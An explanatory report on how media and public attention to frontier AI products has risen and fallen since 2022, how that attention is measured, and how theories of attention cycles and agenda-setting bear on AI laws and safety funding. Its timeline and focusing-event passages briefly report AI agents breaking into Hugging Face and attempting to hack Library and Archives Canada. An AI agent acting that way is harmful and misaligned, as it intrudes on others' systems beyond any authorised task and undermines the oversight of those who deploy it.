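# Public and media attention to frontier AI products, and its effect on safety funding and policy

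## What attention is, how it is measured, and its main rises and falls since 2022

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the products companies build on them. The best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Public attention to AI has since risen, levelled off and risen again. Over the same four years, governments passed the first laws aimed at such models, and philanthropies, governments and AI companies funded work to prevent severe harm from them.

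Public and media attention may have led to the laws and the safety funding. But AI models also became far more capable in those years, and a few of the donors who fund safety work became far richer. Either change could have influenced lawmakers and grant-makers even without news coverage.

### Attention, concern, salience and support

Attention is how much notice a subject gets, such as how many articles journalists write about it, how often people search for it, and how often politicians mention it. Concern is the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried about it. Salience is how much the subject matters to people compared with other subjects, which neither attention nor concern measures. Good Authority, a political science website, describes an issue as salient when many people begin to attach greater importance to it, and adds that salience is always relative because time and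 mental energy are limited. Support for a policy is the share of people who favour a particular measure, whether or not they think about it regularly.

A poll for the magazine *The Argument* separates concern from salience unusually well because it asked the same people about both. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on 3,008 registered American voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The poll found that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two top issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, and about 4% who ranked it there without thinking extinction likely. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because respondents could choose only two issues and those who left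 AI out may still care about it a good deal.

The cost of living crowds out AI as a voting issue. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 84% named the cost of living and 35% named AI, so at least 49% named the cost of living but not AI. Yet in another AP-NORC poll a fortnight earlier, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

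Support for rules can be even higher. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which EconoTimes also covered, 86% of adults favoured independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. The 35% suggests that opposing such standards would lose a politician fewer votes than the 86% alone might imply.

### Five measures and their faults

The most common measure of attention is a count of articles or broadcasts that contain a given word. About six months after ChatGPT appeared, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, made such counts for *How the media is covering ChatGPT* in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. It counted online stories in the Media Cloud database and television mentions in an archive of news broadcasts. Business channels, led by CNBC, had covered chatbots more than general cable news channels had, so the total depends on which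 outlets are included. It also depends on the search word. ChatGPT had drawn about as much coverage as Bitcoin did in 2021, but much less than the word "cryptocurrency".

Even a perfect count of news coverage would measure what journalists produced, not what people took in. Television stations ran chatbot stories almost daily from early 2023, but in April of that year, CJR noted, about half of the voters in a Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

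Search data are a closer measure of the public's own curiosity. The usual source is Google Trends, which scores how often people search for a term from 0 to 100. Google divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the resulting shares so that the largest on the graph scores 100, according to the Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists. A score of 50 therefore means half the largest share, and does not show how many searches there were.

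Some invented figures show the effect for one week in each of four months, on a graph that covers either the first year alone or both years.

| Week in | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Score, year 1 only | Score, both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February, year 1 | 2 million | 1 billion | 0.2% | 40 | 10 |
| June, year 1 | 5 million | 1 billion | 0.5% | 100 | 25 |
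| December, year 1 | 4 million | 2 billion | 0.2% | 40 | 10 |
| March, year 2 | 40 million | 2 billion | 2.0% | not on the graph | 100 |

June scores 100 on the one-year graph because Google Trends scores each month relative to the highest point shown. If the graph is extended by a few months, June's score drops to 25, although the number of searches in June has not changed. A Google News Initiative exercise for journalists shows the same effect with searches for veganism, where switching from 2017 alone to the past five years moves the 100 to another date. Scores also adjust for total searches, so December gets the same score as February despite having twice as many searches for the term, because searches overall had doubled. Two Trends graphs from different articles are therefore hard to compare unless both cover the same dates and places.

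The main weakness of search data, however, is that they don't show why people search. Searches by a student who wants the login page, an investor, and a person frightened of extinction are all counted together. Google cautions that Trends is "not a scientific poll" and that a spike shows only that many people are searching for a topic "for some unspecified reason".

Surveys can ask about motives, and most surveys on AI use closed questions, which name the subject and offer a fixed set of answers. The AP-NORC question about speed, for example, offered "too fast", "too slow" and "about right". Many of the questions behind Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 7 in 10 Americans thought that AI would cut jobs, were also closed. Such questions raise AI with people who may not have thought about it for weeks, and who can say they are worried without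 giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

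Open-ended survey questions show whether people think of AI without being prompted. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone between 1 and 19 July 2026. Of these, 28% mentioned poor leadership and the government, and 11% mentioned the cost of living. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology". From January to July, that category reached 1% only once, in April. Its share was this low even though people could give more than one answer, and the July percentages add up to 133%.

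How those replies are sorted changes the result. A truck driver who says that self-driving trucks will take his job could be counted under technology or unemployment. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, grouped replies only if they used exactly the same word. "Inflation" came first in every round of its survey with only 6.1% to 7.5%, and it notes that Gallup's broader headings can produce higher figures.

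The open question may also be a poor measure of how much people care about a subject. The political scientists Jennings and Wlezien used British data to compare questions about the most important "problem" with questions about the most important "issue". The replies were very similar, and both mostly followed whether people thought something was going badly. A person may care deeply about schools and never mention them while the schools are good. So Gallup's tiny figure for technology is good evidence that few Americans see AI as the country's main problem today, but weaker evidence of how they would react if something went badly wrong.

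Researchers usually measure politicians' attention by counting mentions in a legislature's official record, such as the *Congressional Record* in the United States or *Hansard* in Britain. These records go back many decades and cover everyone who speaks, which makes it easy to compare one year with another. But a passing reference in a speech about farming counts as much as an hour on AI safety, and a few enthusiasts can raise the total while most of their colleagues ignore the subject.

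### Rises and falls since November 2022

| Date | Movement | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | Start of the rise | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gains over a million users within days |
| January and February 2023 | Steep rise in news coverage | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google announces a rival, Bard |
| March to November 2023 | Renewed rise | Researchers and company heads sign public warnings, and Britain hosts the first AI safety summit |
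| 2024 | Levelling | AI stays in the news but the steep climb ends |
| January 2025 | Sharp rise | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap model close to the best American ones, and technology shares fall |
| August 2025 | Fall in expectations | OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints many users, and talk of an AI bubble grows |
| Early 2026 | Rise | Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, win notice well beyond programmers |
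| July 2026 | Sharp rise | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Autumn 2026 | Continued rise | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown, and President Trump opposes one |

The August 2025 entry differs from the others because it records a fall in people's opinion of the technology rather than in attention to it. Articles about disappointment still add to the article count, so attention can rise while enthusiasm falls.

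Dates also need care, because the public often learns of an event long after it happened. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists attempts by AI agents to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. Transluce, the research group that found them, reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. By then OpenAI was reviewing what its own agents had done on the internet. Some of that autumn's alarming news therefore came from people searching old records after the Hugging Face break-in, so a monthly count of stories would make the incidents look more recent than they were.

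### What counts as safety funding

Safety funding is money that philanthropies, governments or companies spend to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Published totals for a single year can differ several-fold solely because the people who compile them define safety funding differently.

The narrowest totals of AI safety funding include only charitable grants for technical research, such as work on keeping an AI model from deceiving its operators. Wider totals add research on law and policy, training for newcomers to the field, and campaigning. Some also include funding for government bodies that test new models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The widest include work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which many people would call AI safety but which mostly concerns less extreme harms.

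Company spending is the hardest to classify. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and her employer seldom publishes how it divides her salary between the two. Excluding such work from the total would leave out much of the safety work at frontier AI companies, but including all of it would count ordinary product development as safety spending.

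Funding figures also depend on how analysts date multi-year grants. If a foundation announces a three-year, $30 million grant in 2023, one analyst may record all $30 million in 2023, while another records $10 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Only the first series has a spike in 2023, a year of intense publicity. A careless analyst may also count the same money twice if a donor gives it to a fund and the fund then gives it to a university.

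### From a product to a law or a grant

The claim that attention to AI products leads to AI laws and safety funding depends on four links: products draw media coverage, coverage affects public opinion, opinion affects policy, and attention increases funding. Any of these links could be weak even if the others are strong.

CJR found that online coverage took off only about two months after ChatGPT's release, around the time that Microsoft and Google brought out their own chatbots. Rivalry between large companies, and the publicity that came with it, may have contributed as much to the coverage as ChatGPT itself did.

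The effect of coverage on opinion is harder to isolate. According to GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, a short analysis by a group that monitors news worldwide, mentions of ChatGPT rose sharply from 4 December 2022, held steady, and began to climb again from 4 January. Searches followed nearly the same path. Articles may have prompted people to search, or editors may have responded to readers' curiosity. It is also possible that neither influenced the other much and that people's experience of the chatbot was a confounder, driving both and making one look like the cause of the other. Searches also don't measure opinion, since people who look something up may come away no more worried than before.

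It is hard to know which public opinions affect policy. Legislators may respond to the large majorities who favour safety standards, or they may notice that few voters name AI unprompted and focus on prices instead. Politicians also respond to other pressures. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, at a time when 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast.

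Media attention may affect safety funding without first changing public opinion, since a donor can read the headlines and write a cheque the next week. But funding and policy can also change for reasons other than media attention. A donor whose shares in an AI company have tripled in value has more to give regardless of press coverage, and a startling new model can alarm a government's own experts in the same week that it fills the front pages.

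## Theories of why attention rises and fades, and when it should change policy

Theories of how public attention moves, and of what it does to policy, are much older than ChatGPT. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wanted to explain why American alarm about the environment had grown so much faster than the damage to it. He proposed an issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem depends less on how bad the problem is than on how the news media and the public react to it. The cycle has five stages:

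1. **Pre-problem stage.** A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but most people take little notice.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, frighten the public. People are also confident that the country can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of Americans like driving.
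4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually reaching its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem stage.** Interest is low and revives only now and then. But the institutions and programmes that governments created at the peak "almost always persist", so the problem gets more attention and effort than it did before its discovery.

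Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to have three features. A minority, usually under 15% of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, as happened when riots stopped filling the evening news.

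### How well AI fits the cycle

Most of the harms AI does today have the first feature. A voice-cloning scam can take a family's savings while most of its neighbours lose nothing. Catastrophe is a less clear case, because it would hurt everyone but has not yet hurt anyone, so there are no victims to keep the subject in the news. Mass unemployment would not have this feature. If AI put a large part of the country out of work, people would notice without being reminded by journalists, as they do with the cost of living.

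AI has the second feature more clearly. Chatbot users, the companies that sell chatbots and those companies' investors would all lose something if governments slowed development. President Trump has argued that a slowdown would also hurt the country by helping China. Downs would expect enthusiasm for strict rules to weaken as more people noticed these losses.

The third feature fits AI badly. A river that has been dirty for ten years is no longer news, but AI companies release new products every few months, and each can do something the last one could not. Reporters therefore have new material even without an accident or scandal.

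This steady improvement also makes the cycle harder to apply, because the cycle describes attention changing while the problem stays roughly the same. Downs even thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards. With AI, the problem has grown since the public took an interest. The agents of 2026 broke into another company's computers, which the chatbot of 2022 could not have done. The return of attention in 2026 might be either one of the occasional revivals that Downs expected in his last stage or a reasonable response to a new and larger problem.

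The cycle gives no way to choose between these readings. Its stages can last any length of time and the final one allows for revivals, so almost any graph of attention fits it. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) collects other criticisms from researchers, including that Downs said too little about what drives the cycle and about competition between issues. It cites the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued in 1988 that newspapers and legislatures have room for only a few problems at once. On that account, AI could drop out of the news because a war began, even if nobody had become bored with it.

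### What remains after the peak

The claim that institutions outlast attention is easier to test. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government had set up for its War on Poverty and which still existed in 1972, when poverty had faded from the news. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, continued elsewhere in the government.

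*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examines 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the United States created, replaced or closed a federal organisation. For each of twelve policy areas, Peters and Hogwood compared the decade with the most reorganisation to the decade when public concern was highest, as measured by Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. The two peaks fell in the same decade in seven areas, and reorganisation peaked one decade after public concern in four more. Welfare was the only area where reorganisation peaked first.

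Peters and Hogwood also reported that organisational activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs. But their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" runs to the middle of 1982, so there was more time for changes to occur in the later periods. Their counts per year give a more mixed result.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
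| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. (Peters and Hogwood's average also included education, but by their own count education peaked in the 1970s, leaving no later decade to compare.) The Cold War probably explains much of the rise in defence. The measure is also rough, since it gives closing an agency the same weight as founding one.

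Budgets are a harder test than survival, because a government can keep an agency open but cut its funding. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes how American funding for energy rose sharply after the oil embargoes of the 1970s and later fell to a small fraction of its peak. Spending on housing, transportation, science and agriculture also fell in real terms or settled below an earlier high. So a government institute for testing AI models could well survive a loss of public interest, but it might no longer have the money to test them.

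### Hype, and what promises are for

The hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner popularised in the 1990s, is about technologies, whereas Downs wrote about problems. A breakthrough sets off publicity, and hopes climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint. Companies slowly learn what the technology is good for, and it reaches a "plateau of productivity" when it is in ordinary use.

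The curve describes a pattern that many people recognise, but it is a poor general law. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, note that scholars have criticised it as a folk theory. Studies of actual technologies have found several rounds of hype and disappointment, with smaller rounds inside larger ones, and have found optimistic and pessimistic accounts circulating at the same time. The curve also doesn't fit technologies that fail permanently, which never reach the plateau, or those that people adopt steadily, which have no trough.

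News coverage of AI fits Gartner's hype cycle poorly. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles on AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. Coverage climbed from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then declined. It surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, whereas an analyst using the curve in early 2022 might have expected a few years of gradual recovery.

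Researchers in the sociology of expectations are less interested in whether a promise about a technology is accurate than in what effects it has. Vicsek and colleagues explain that a bold forecast can attract investors, give scientists a common goal and help officials justify a policy. For example, a founder who says that her product will transform medicine may be wrong and still raise money, hire engineers and get a meeting with a minister. On this view, hype is part of how companies build a technology, whereas in Gartner's curve it is a mistake that experience later corrects.

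By the same reasoning, a forecast that AI could kill everyone can bring in donations, recruits and political allies. That doesn't show whether the forecast is true, since people raise money with both true and false warnings. But a forecast may affect funding without much public attention, because someone who wants a grant has to convince only one foundation.

### From the news to the political agenda

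None of these accounts explains how coverage might change what people want from politicians. The classic work on that subject is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news available to those voters. The issues ranked almost identically in both, with a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

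McCombs and Shaw called this effect agenda-setting. Coverage can change which issues people think important without changing their opinions about those issues. Coverage of AI should therefore raise its salience, and could do so without adding to the large majority who already favour safety standards.

Their result was weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. They combined all the voters' answers and studied a single period, so they could not show that the news coverage came before the voters' concerns. Editors and voters may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War. AI is also an awkward case for the theory, because after more than three years of heavy coverage, hardly any Americans mention it when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem.

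*Impacting Public Policy*, a review of thirty years of agenda-setting research, concluded that the media seldom have much direct effect on policymakers but sometimes have a significant indirect effect through public opinion. Policymakers can also influence the media. Vicsek and colleagues point out that reporters depend on governments and companies for much of their information. A burst of stories about an AI bill may therefore originate with the bill's sponsors.

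### Windows and focusing events

A government that is paying attention to an issue still needs a proposal to enact. John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed American officials, lobbyists and researchers working on health and transport, made this point central to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another: problems, which people notice through statistics, crises and complaints; proposals, which specialists draft and revise for years, often with no prospect of success; and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and the strength of organised interests.

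A policy window opens when problems, proposals and politics come together, and it usually closes soon afterwards. Kingdon thought a large part was played by policy entrepreneurs, people who have a favourite proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Suppose a senator's adviser drafts a bill on testing frontier AI in a year when AI gets little attention, and nobody reads it. If an AI system then causes a serious accident, her bill may become law within months because it is the only one ready. If she had started drafting after the accident, public interest might have faded before she finished.

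The weakness of this theory is that people tend to judge whether a window was open by whether a law passed. A fair test would be to list the ready proposals before the event and then see which of them advanced.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents as "focusing events". These events are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Birkland found that most of the events he examined changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. After an accident with an AI agent, for example, campaigners would want to discuss all frontier AI, while the company would prefer to discuss only the specific fault and its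 fix.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an obvious candidate for a focusing event. The attempts to hack into Library and Archives Canada are a weaker one, because nobody told the Canadian government about them until months later. Attention does not guarantee new policy. When genetically modified corn approved only for animals turned up in American taco shells in 2000, coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, but Nisbet and Huge describe the regulatory changes that followed as incremental at most.

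### Why budgets stand still and then jump

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy areas stay quiet for long periods and then change suddenly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Most of the time, a small group of officials, companies and experts manages a policy area and shares a favourable view of it, as was once the case with American nuclear power. Opponents can break up this arrangement by reframing the issue, for example by emphasising the danger of an accident instead of cheap electricity. New people then join the argument, Congress takes it up, and policy can change a great deal in a short time.

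Jones and Baumgartner's later book illustrates this pattern with a quotation from the lobbyist Tom Korologos: "The things Congress does best are nothing and overreacting." The book traces the pattern to limited attention and to what they call friction. A legislature can think seriously about only a few subjects at once, and a new American law usually needs the support of the House, a large majority in the Senate and the president. Unlike gridlock, friction can give way. Pressure for change builds until it is strong enough to move the old policy, and the change is then a large one.

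Friction can turn steady growth in need into sudden jumps in funding. Suppose that the need for AI testing grows by 5% a year, but Congress reconsiders the budget only when need exceeds funding by at least 25%. After four years the gap is about 22%, and the budget has not changed. In the fifth year the gap reaches 28%, and Congress raises the budget by 28% to close it.

In an invented example of 100 programmes, 46 grow by 1% in a single year, 46 shrink by 1%, four grow by 40% and four shrink by 40%. The next table compares these changes with a normal distribution, or bell curve, that has the same average and standard deviation (about 11 percentage points).

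| Size of the change, up or down | Invented programmes | Programmes expected under a bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2% | 92 | 14 |
| 2% to 30% | 0 | 85 |
| Over 30% | 8 | 1 |

On a graph, the 92 tiny changes make a tall, narrow peak and the eight large ones make "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. This example has no moderate changes. Real budgets have some, but the shape is similar. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) collected 3,581 annual changes in categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2009. They measured the shape with L-kurtosis, a statistic that is higher when a distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and was 0.571 for the budget changes.

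Baumgartner and Epp also checked whether new presidents caused the jumps. Punctuations, which they defined as changes in the top or bottom 5%, made up 10.1% of changes in a president's first budget and 10.0% in later ones. The type of spending mattered more. Spending that Congress sets each year had a more extreme distribution of changes than spending set by a legal formula, and Social Security, which depends largely on the number of older people, had no punctuations at all. Government funding for AI safety isn't set by such a formula, so it should be among the types more prone to jumps.

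However, fat tails do not prove that friction is the cause. Disaster relief spending fluctuates sharply partly because hurricane damage does, and pooling a few volatile programmes with many stable ones would produce a peak and fat tails even if Congress responded to each need promptly and in proportion. Baumgartner and Epp acknowledge that researchers can seldom measure the information to which a budget responds. The distribution also does not measure attention.

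There is better evidence that friction increases at later stages of the policy process. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) reports this pattern in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Speeches about AI should therefore follow the news more closely than laws or budgets do.

The order of the changes also matters, because it shows whether an increase lasted. A budget that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by a third the next is back where it started, but it appears in the graph as two large changes. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, note that nearly all earlier tests ignored chronology in this way, and they examine trends over several years instead.

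### Four predictions for AI safety money

These theories lead to different expectations about what happens to safety funding when people lose interest in AI.

| Prediction | Main source of the idea | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money falls when attention falls | The fourth stage of Downs's cycle | Funding keeps growing through quiet periods |
| Money ratchets up at a peak of attention and stays up | The fifth stage of Downs's cycle | Funding returns to its level before the peak |
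| Money moves only when a ready proposal meets an event | Kingdon and Birkland, with the sudden jumps of Jones and Baumgartner | Large increases come in uneventful years, or go to ideas that nobody had prepared |
| Money ignores attention | The sociology of expectations, in which a forecast need persuade only the people with money | Funding follows attention even when AI capabilities and donors' wealth are steady |

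A rise in funding during 2023 would fit all four predictions, because attention rose that year, there were events and proposals, and AI models improved. Periods when attention levelled off or fell are more useful for telling the predictions apart, especially if the models kept improving. If funding fell in such a period, capabilities would be an unlikely reason. If funding held steady or grew, that would count against the first prediction, but it would still be hard to tell a ratchet from indifference to attention. The earlier peak in attention should distinguish the two, because only a ratchet requires a clear rise in funding at that point.

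How attention affects funding may also depend on who provides the money. A government has to get its spending through a legislature, so it should react slowly and then move in jumps. A billionaire can fund an unfashionable subject for ten years without anyone's approval if a friend convinces him that it matters.

Multi-year grants make the ratchet look stronger than it is. If a foundation promises five years of funding at the height of public alarm, it will keep paying after the alarm has passed, even if its trustees have lost interest. Only the renewal decision would show whether the foundation's commitment had outlasted public attention.

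## What counts and content analyses of news show

Testing these predictions requires a record of when attention to AI rose and fell, and news archives provide the longest one. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, how optimistic it was, and whether it expressed specific hopes or fears, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of machines.

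Fast and Horvitz then calculated AI articles as a share of everything the newspaper published each year. That share fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", when funding for the field and confidence in it declined. It was lowest in 1995 and began to rise steeply in late 2009, thirteen years before ChatGPT. The cause of the rise is unclear. Fast and Horvitz mention advances in neural networks and a front-page article about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had helped lead that meeting, so some of the early publicity about losing control of AI may have come from AI researchers.

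Over the thirty years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, but the workers marked only 231 mentions in the whole period. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express the fear.

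### The ChatGPT wave

CJR found that online coverage of ChatGPT took about two months to increase sharply. The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021* dates the peak in CJR's count to 7 and 8 February 2023, when Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot. Coverage had already risen in late January, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. After the February peak, it stayed more than twice as high as in late January for the rest of the months CJR studied, and it spiked again when the US Congress held a hearing on AI.

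The most detailed study of this period, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), compares the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund used Google to search 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. They retrieved 15,539 articles, of which 5,846 were left after they removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that did not mention AI in the text.

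Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold rise in media attention in their abstract, but their monthly averages rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, a little over sixfold. Even that may be somewhat high, because Google may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from the first six months. They considered these biases and did not think they undermined the results, and search rankings alone are unlikely to produce a rise this large.

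The researchers measured danger language with software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, a risk or a crime. After ChatGPT, the share of articles with at least one such label in a sentence mentioning AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, a modest change compared with the growth in the number of articles. Based on these percentages, the number of articles with danger language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have risen to about 317.

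A sentence about danger may also describe AI as the remedy, for example when a bank uses it to detect fraud. Two people therefore read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones, so the software's percentages understate the change in tone. Much of the increase came from practical misuse, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. References to "AI risks" that named no particular harm also roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences.

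### What sets off a peak

The longest recent count comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found 293,729 articles about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, in mainstream online media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. There were fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. The researchers grouped similar articles by computer and had a language model write a title for each group. Some of the main topics in the busiest months were:

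| Month | Main topics |
| --- | --- |
| January 2023 | ChatGPT's popularity, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, discussions at Davos |
| May 2023 | Talks on regulation in Japan and the G7, a rise in Nvidia's share price, Google's addition of generative AI to its search engine |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI |
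| January 2024 | Predictions for the year, AI features in Samsung phones, Microsoft's overtaking of Apple as the world's most valuable company |
| October 2024 | A $6.6 billion investment in OpenAI, new AI features from Apple, doubts about whether language models can reason |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model, President Trump's announcement of a $500 billion AI infrastructure project |

New models are only one of the subjects covered. The January 2024 peak was especially pronounced, although no major new model came out that month. The published list for November 2023 is selective, and includes Altman's dismissal but not the AI safety summit in Britain.

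These events did not necessarily cause the peaks. AI companies announce something nearly every week, so a researcher who looks for an event in a busy month is likely to find one. Quieter periods had events too. Coverage had nearly halved by March 2025, although Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues do not state from which month. In April, Meta launched a new family of models, and people shared large numbers of AI pictures online in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

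A second count agrees on some of the dates. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage jumped in October 2024 and January 2025 and declined gradually in the middle of 2025. The agreement is useful because the European count depends heavily on its search words. It includes only articles that used phrases such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the title or roughly the first 300 characters, and "ChatGPT" is not on the list. If journalists had simply stopped writing "generative" before "AI", the European count would have fallen even with no change in interest. (The Greek search terms include the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence, which is probably why the Greek government's search for undeclared swimming pools appears among the main generative AI stories of May 2023.)

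The decline in 2025 matters for questions about funding because AI models continued to improve while coverage fell. Both counts end by July 2025, just before GPT-5 disappointed many of its users and a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. A count for 2026 would need the same outlets and search words to be comparable, but those search words would miss articles that discuss "agents" without mentioning generative AI.

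Sweden's newspapers also reacted with a delay. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 318 opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, but judged only 74 to be really about it. The number began to rise quickly in January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release and two months before prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter therefore cannot have started the Swedish debate, though it may have kept it going. The study did not test which events caused the rise.

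A stronger test would choose the events first and then look at how coverage changed. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, did this for the tone of coverage but not its volume. Paluch used software to score how positive the words were in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. He then compared the trend in tone during the 30 days before and after the releases of GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

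The overall trend changed significantly only after GPT-3, when it turned downwards. Few people outside the field noticed GPT-3 at the time, so the downturn may have another cause. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft restricted their sales of facial recognition software, and articles about policing and racial bias would have lowered the score.

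The lack of an overall change after ChatGPT's launch is weak evidence that the launch didn't matter. Paluch's data end on 30 December 2022, about a month before online coverage took off. The overall result also combines opposite changes, since the trend in tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones. Over the full seven years, tone became slightly more negative at a similar rate in all three groups, about 0.03 standard deviations a year.

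Some peaks in coverage also begin with governments. The G7's discussions, the European Parliament's vote in June 2023 and the hearing in Congress all put AI in the news. This makes comparisons of coverage with policy easy to misread. If a parliament votes on an AI bill in June and the number of AI articles doubles that month, the two will be correlated even if no newspaper influenced a legislator.

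### Whether journalists hype AI

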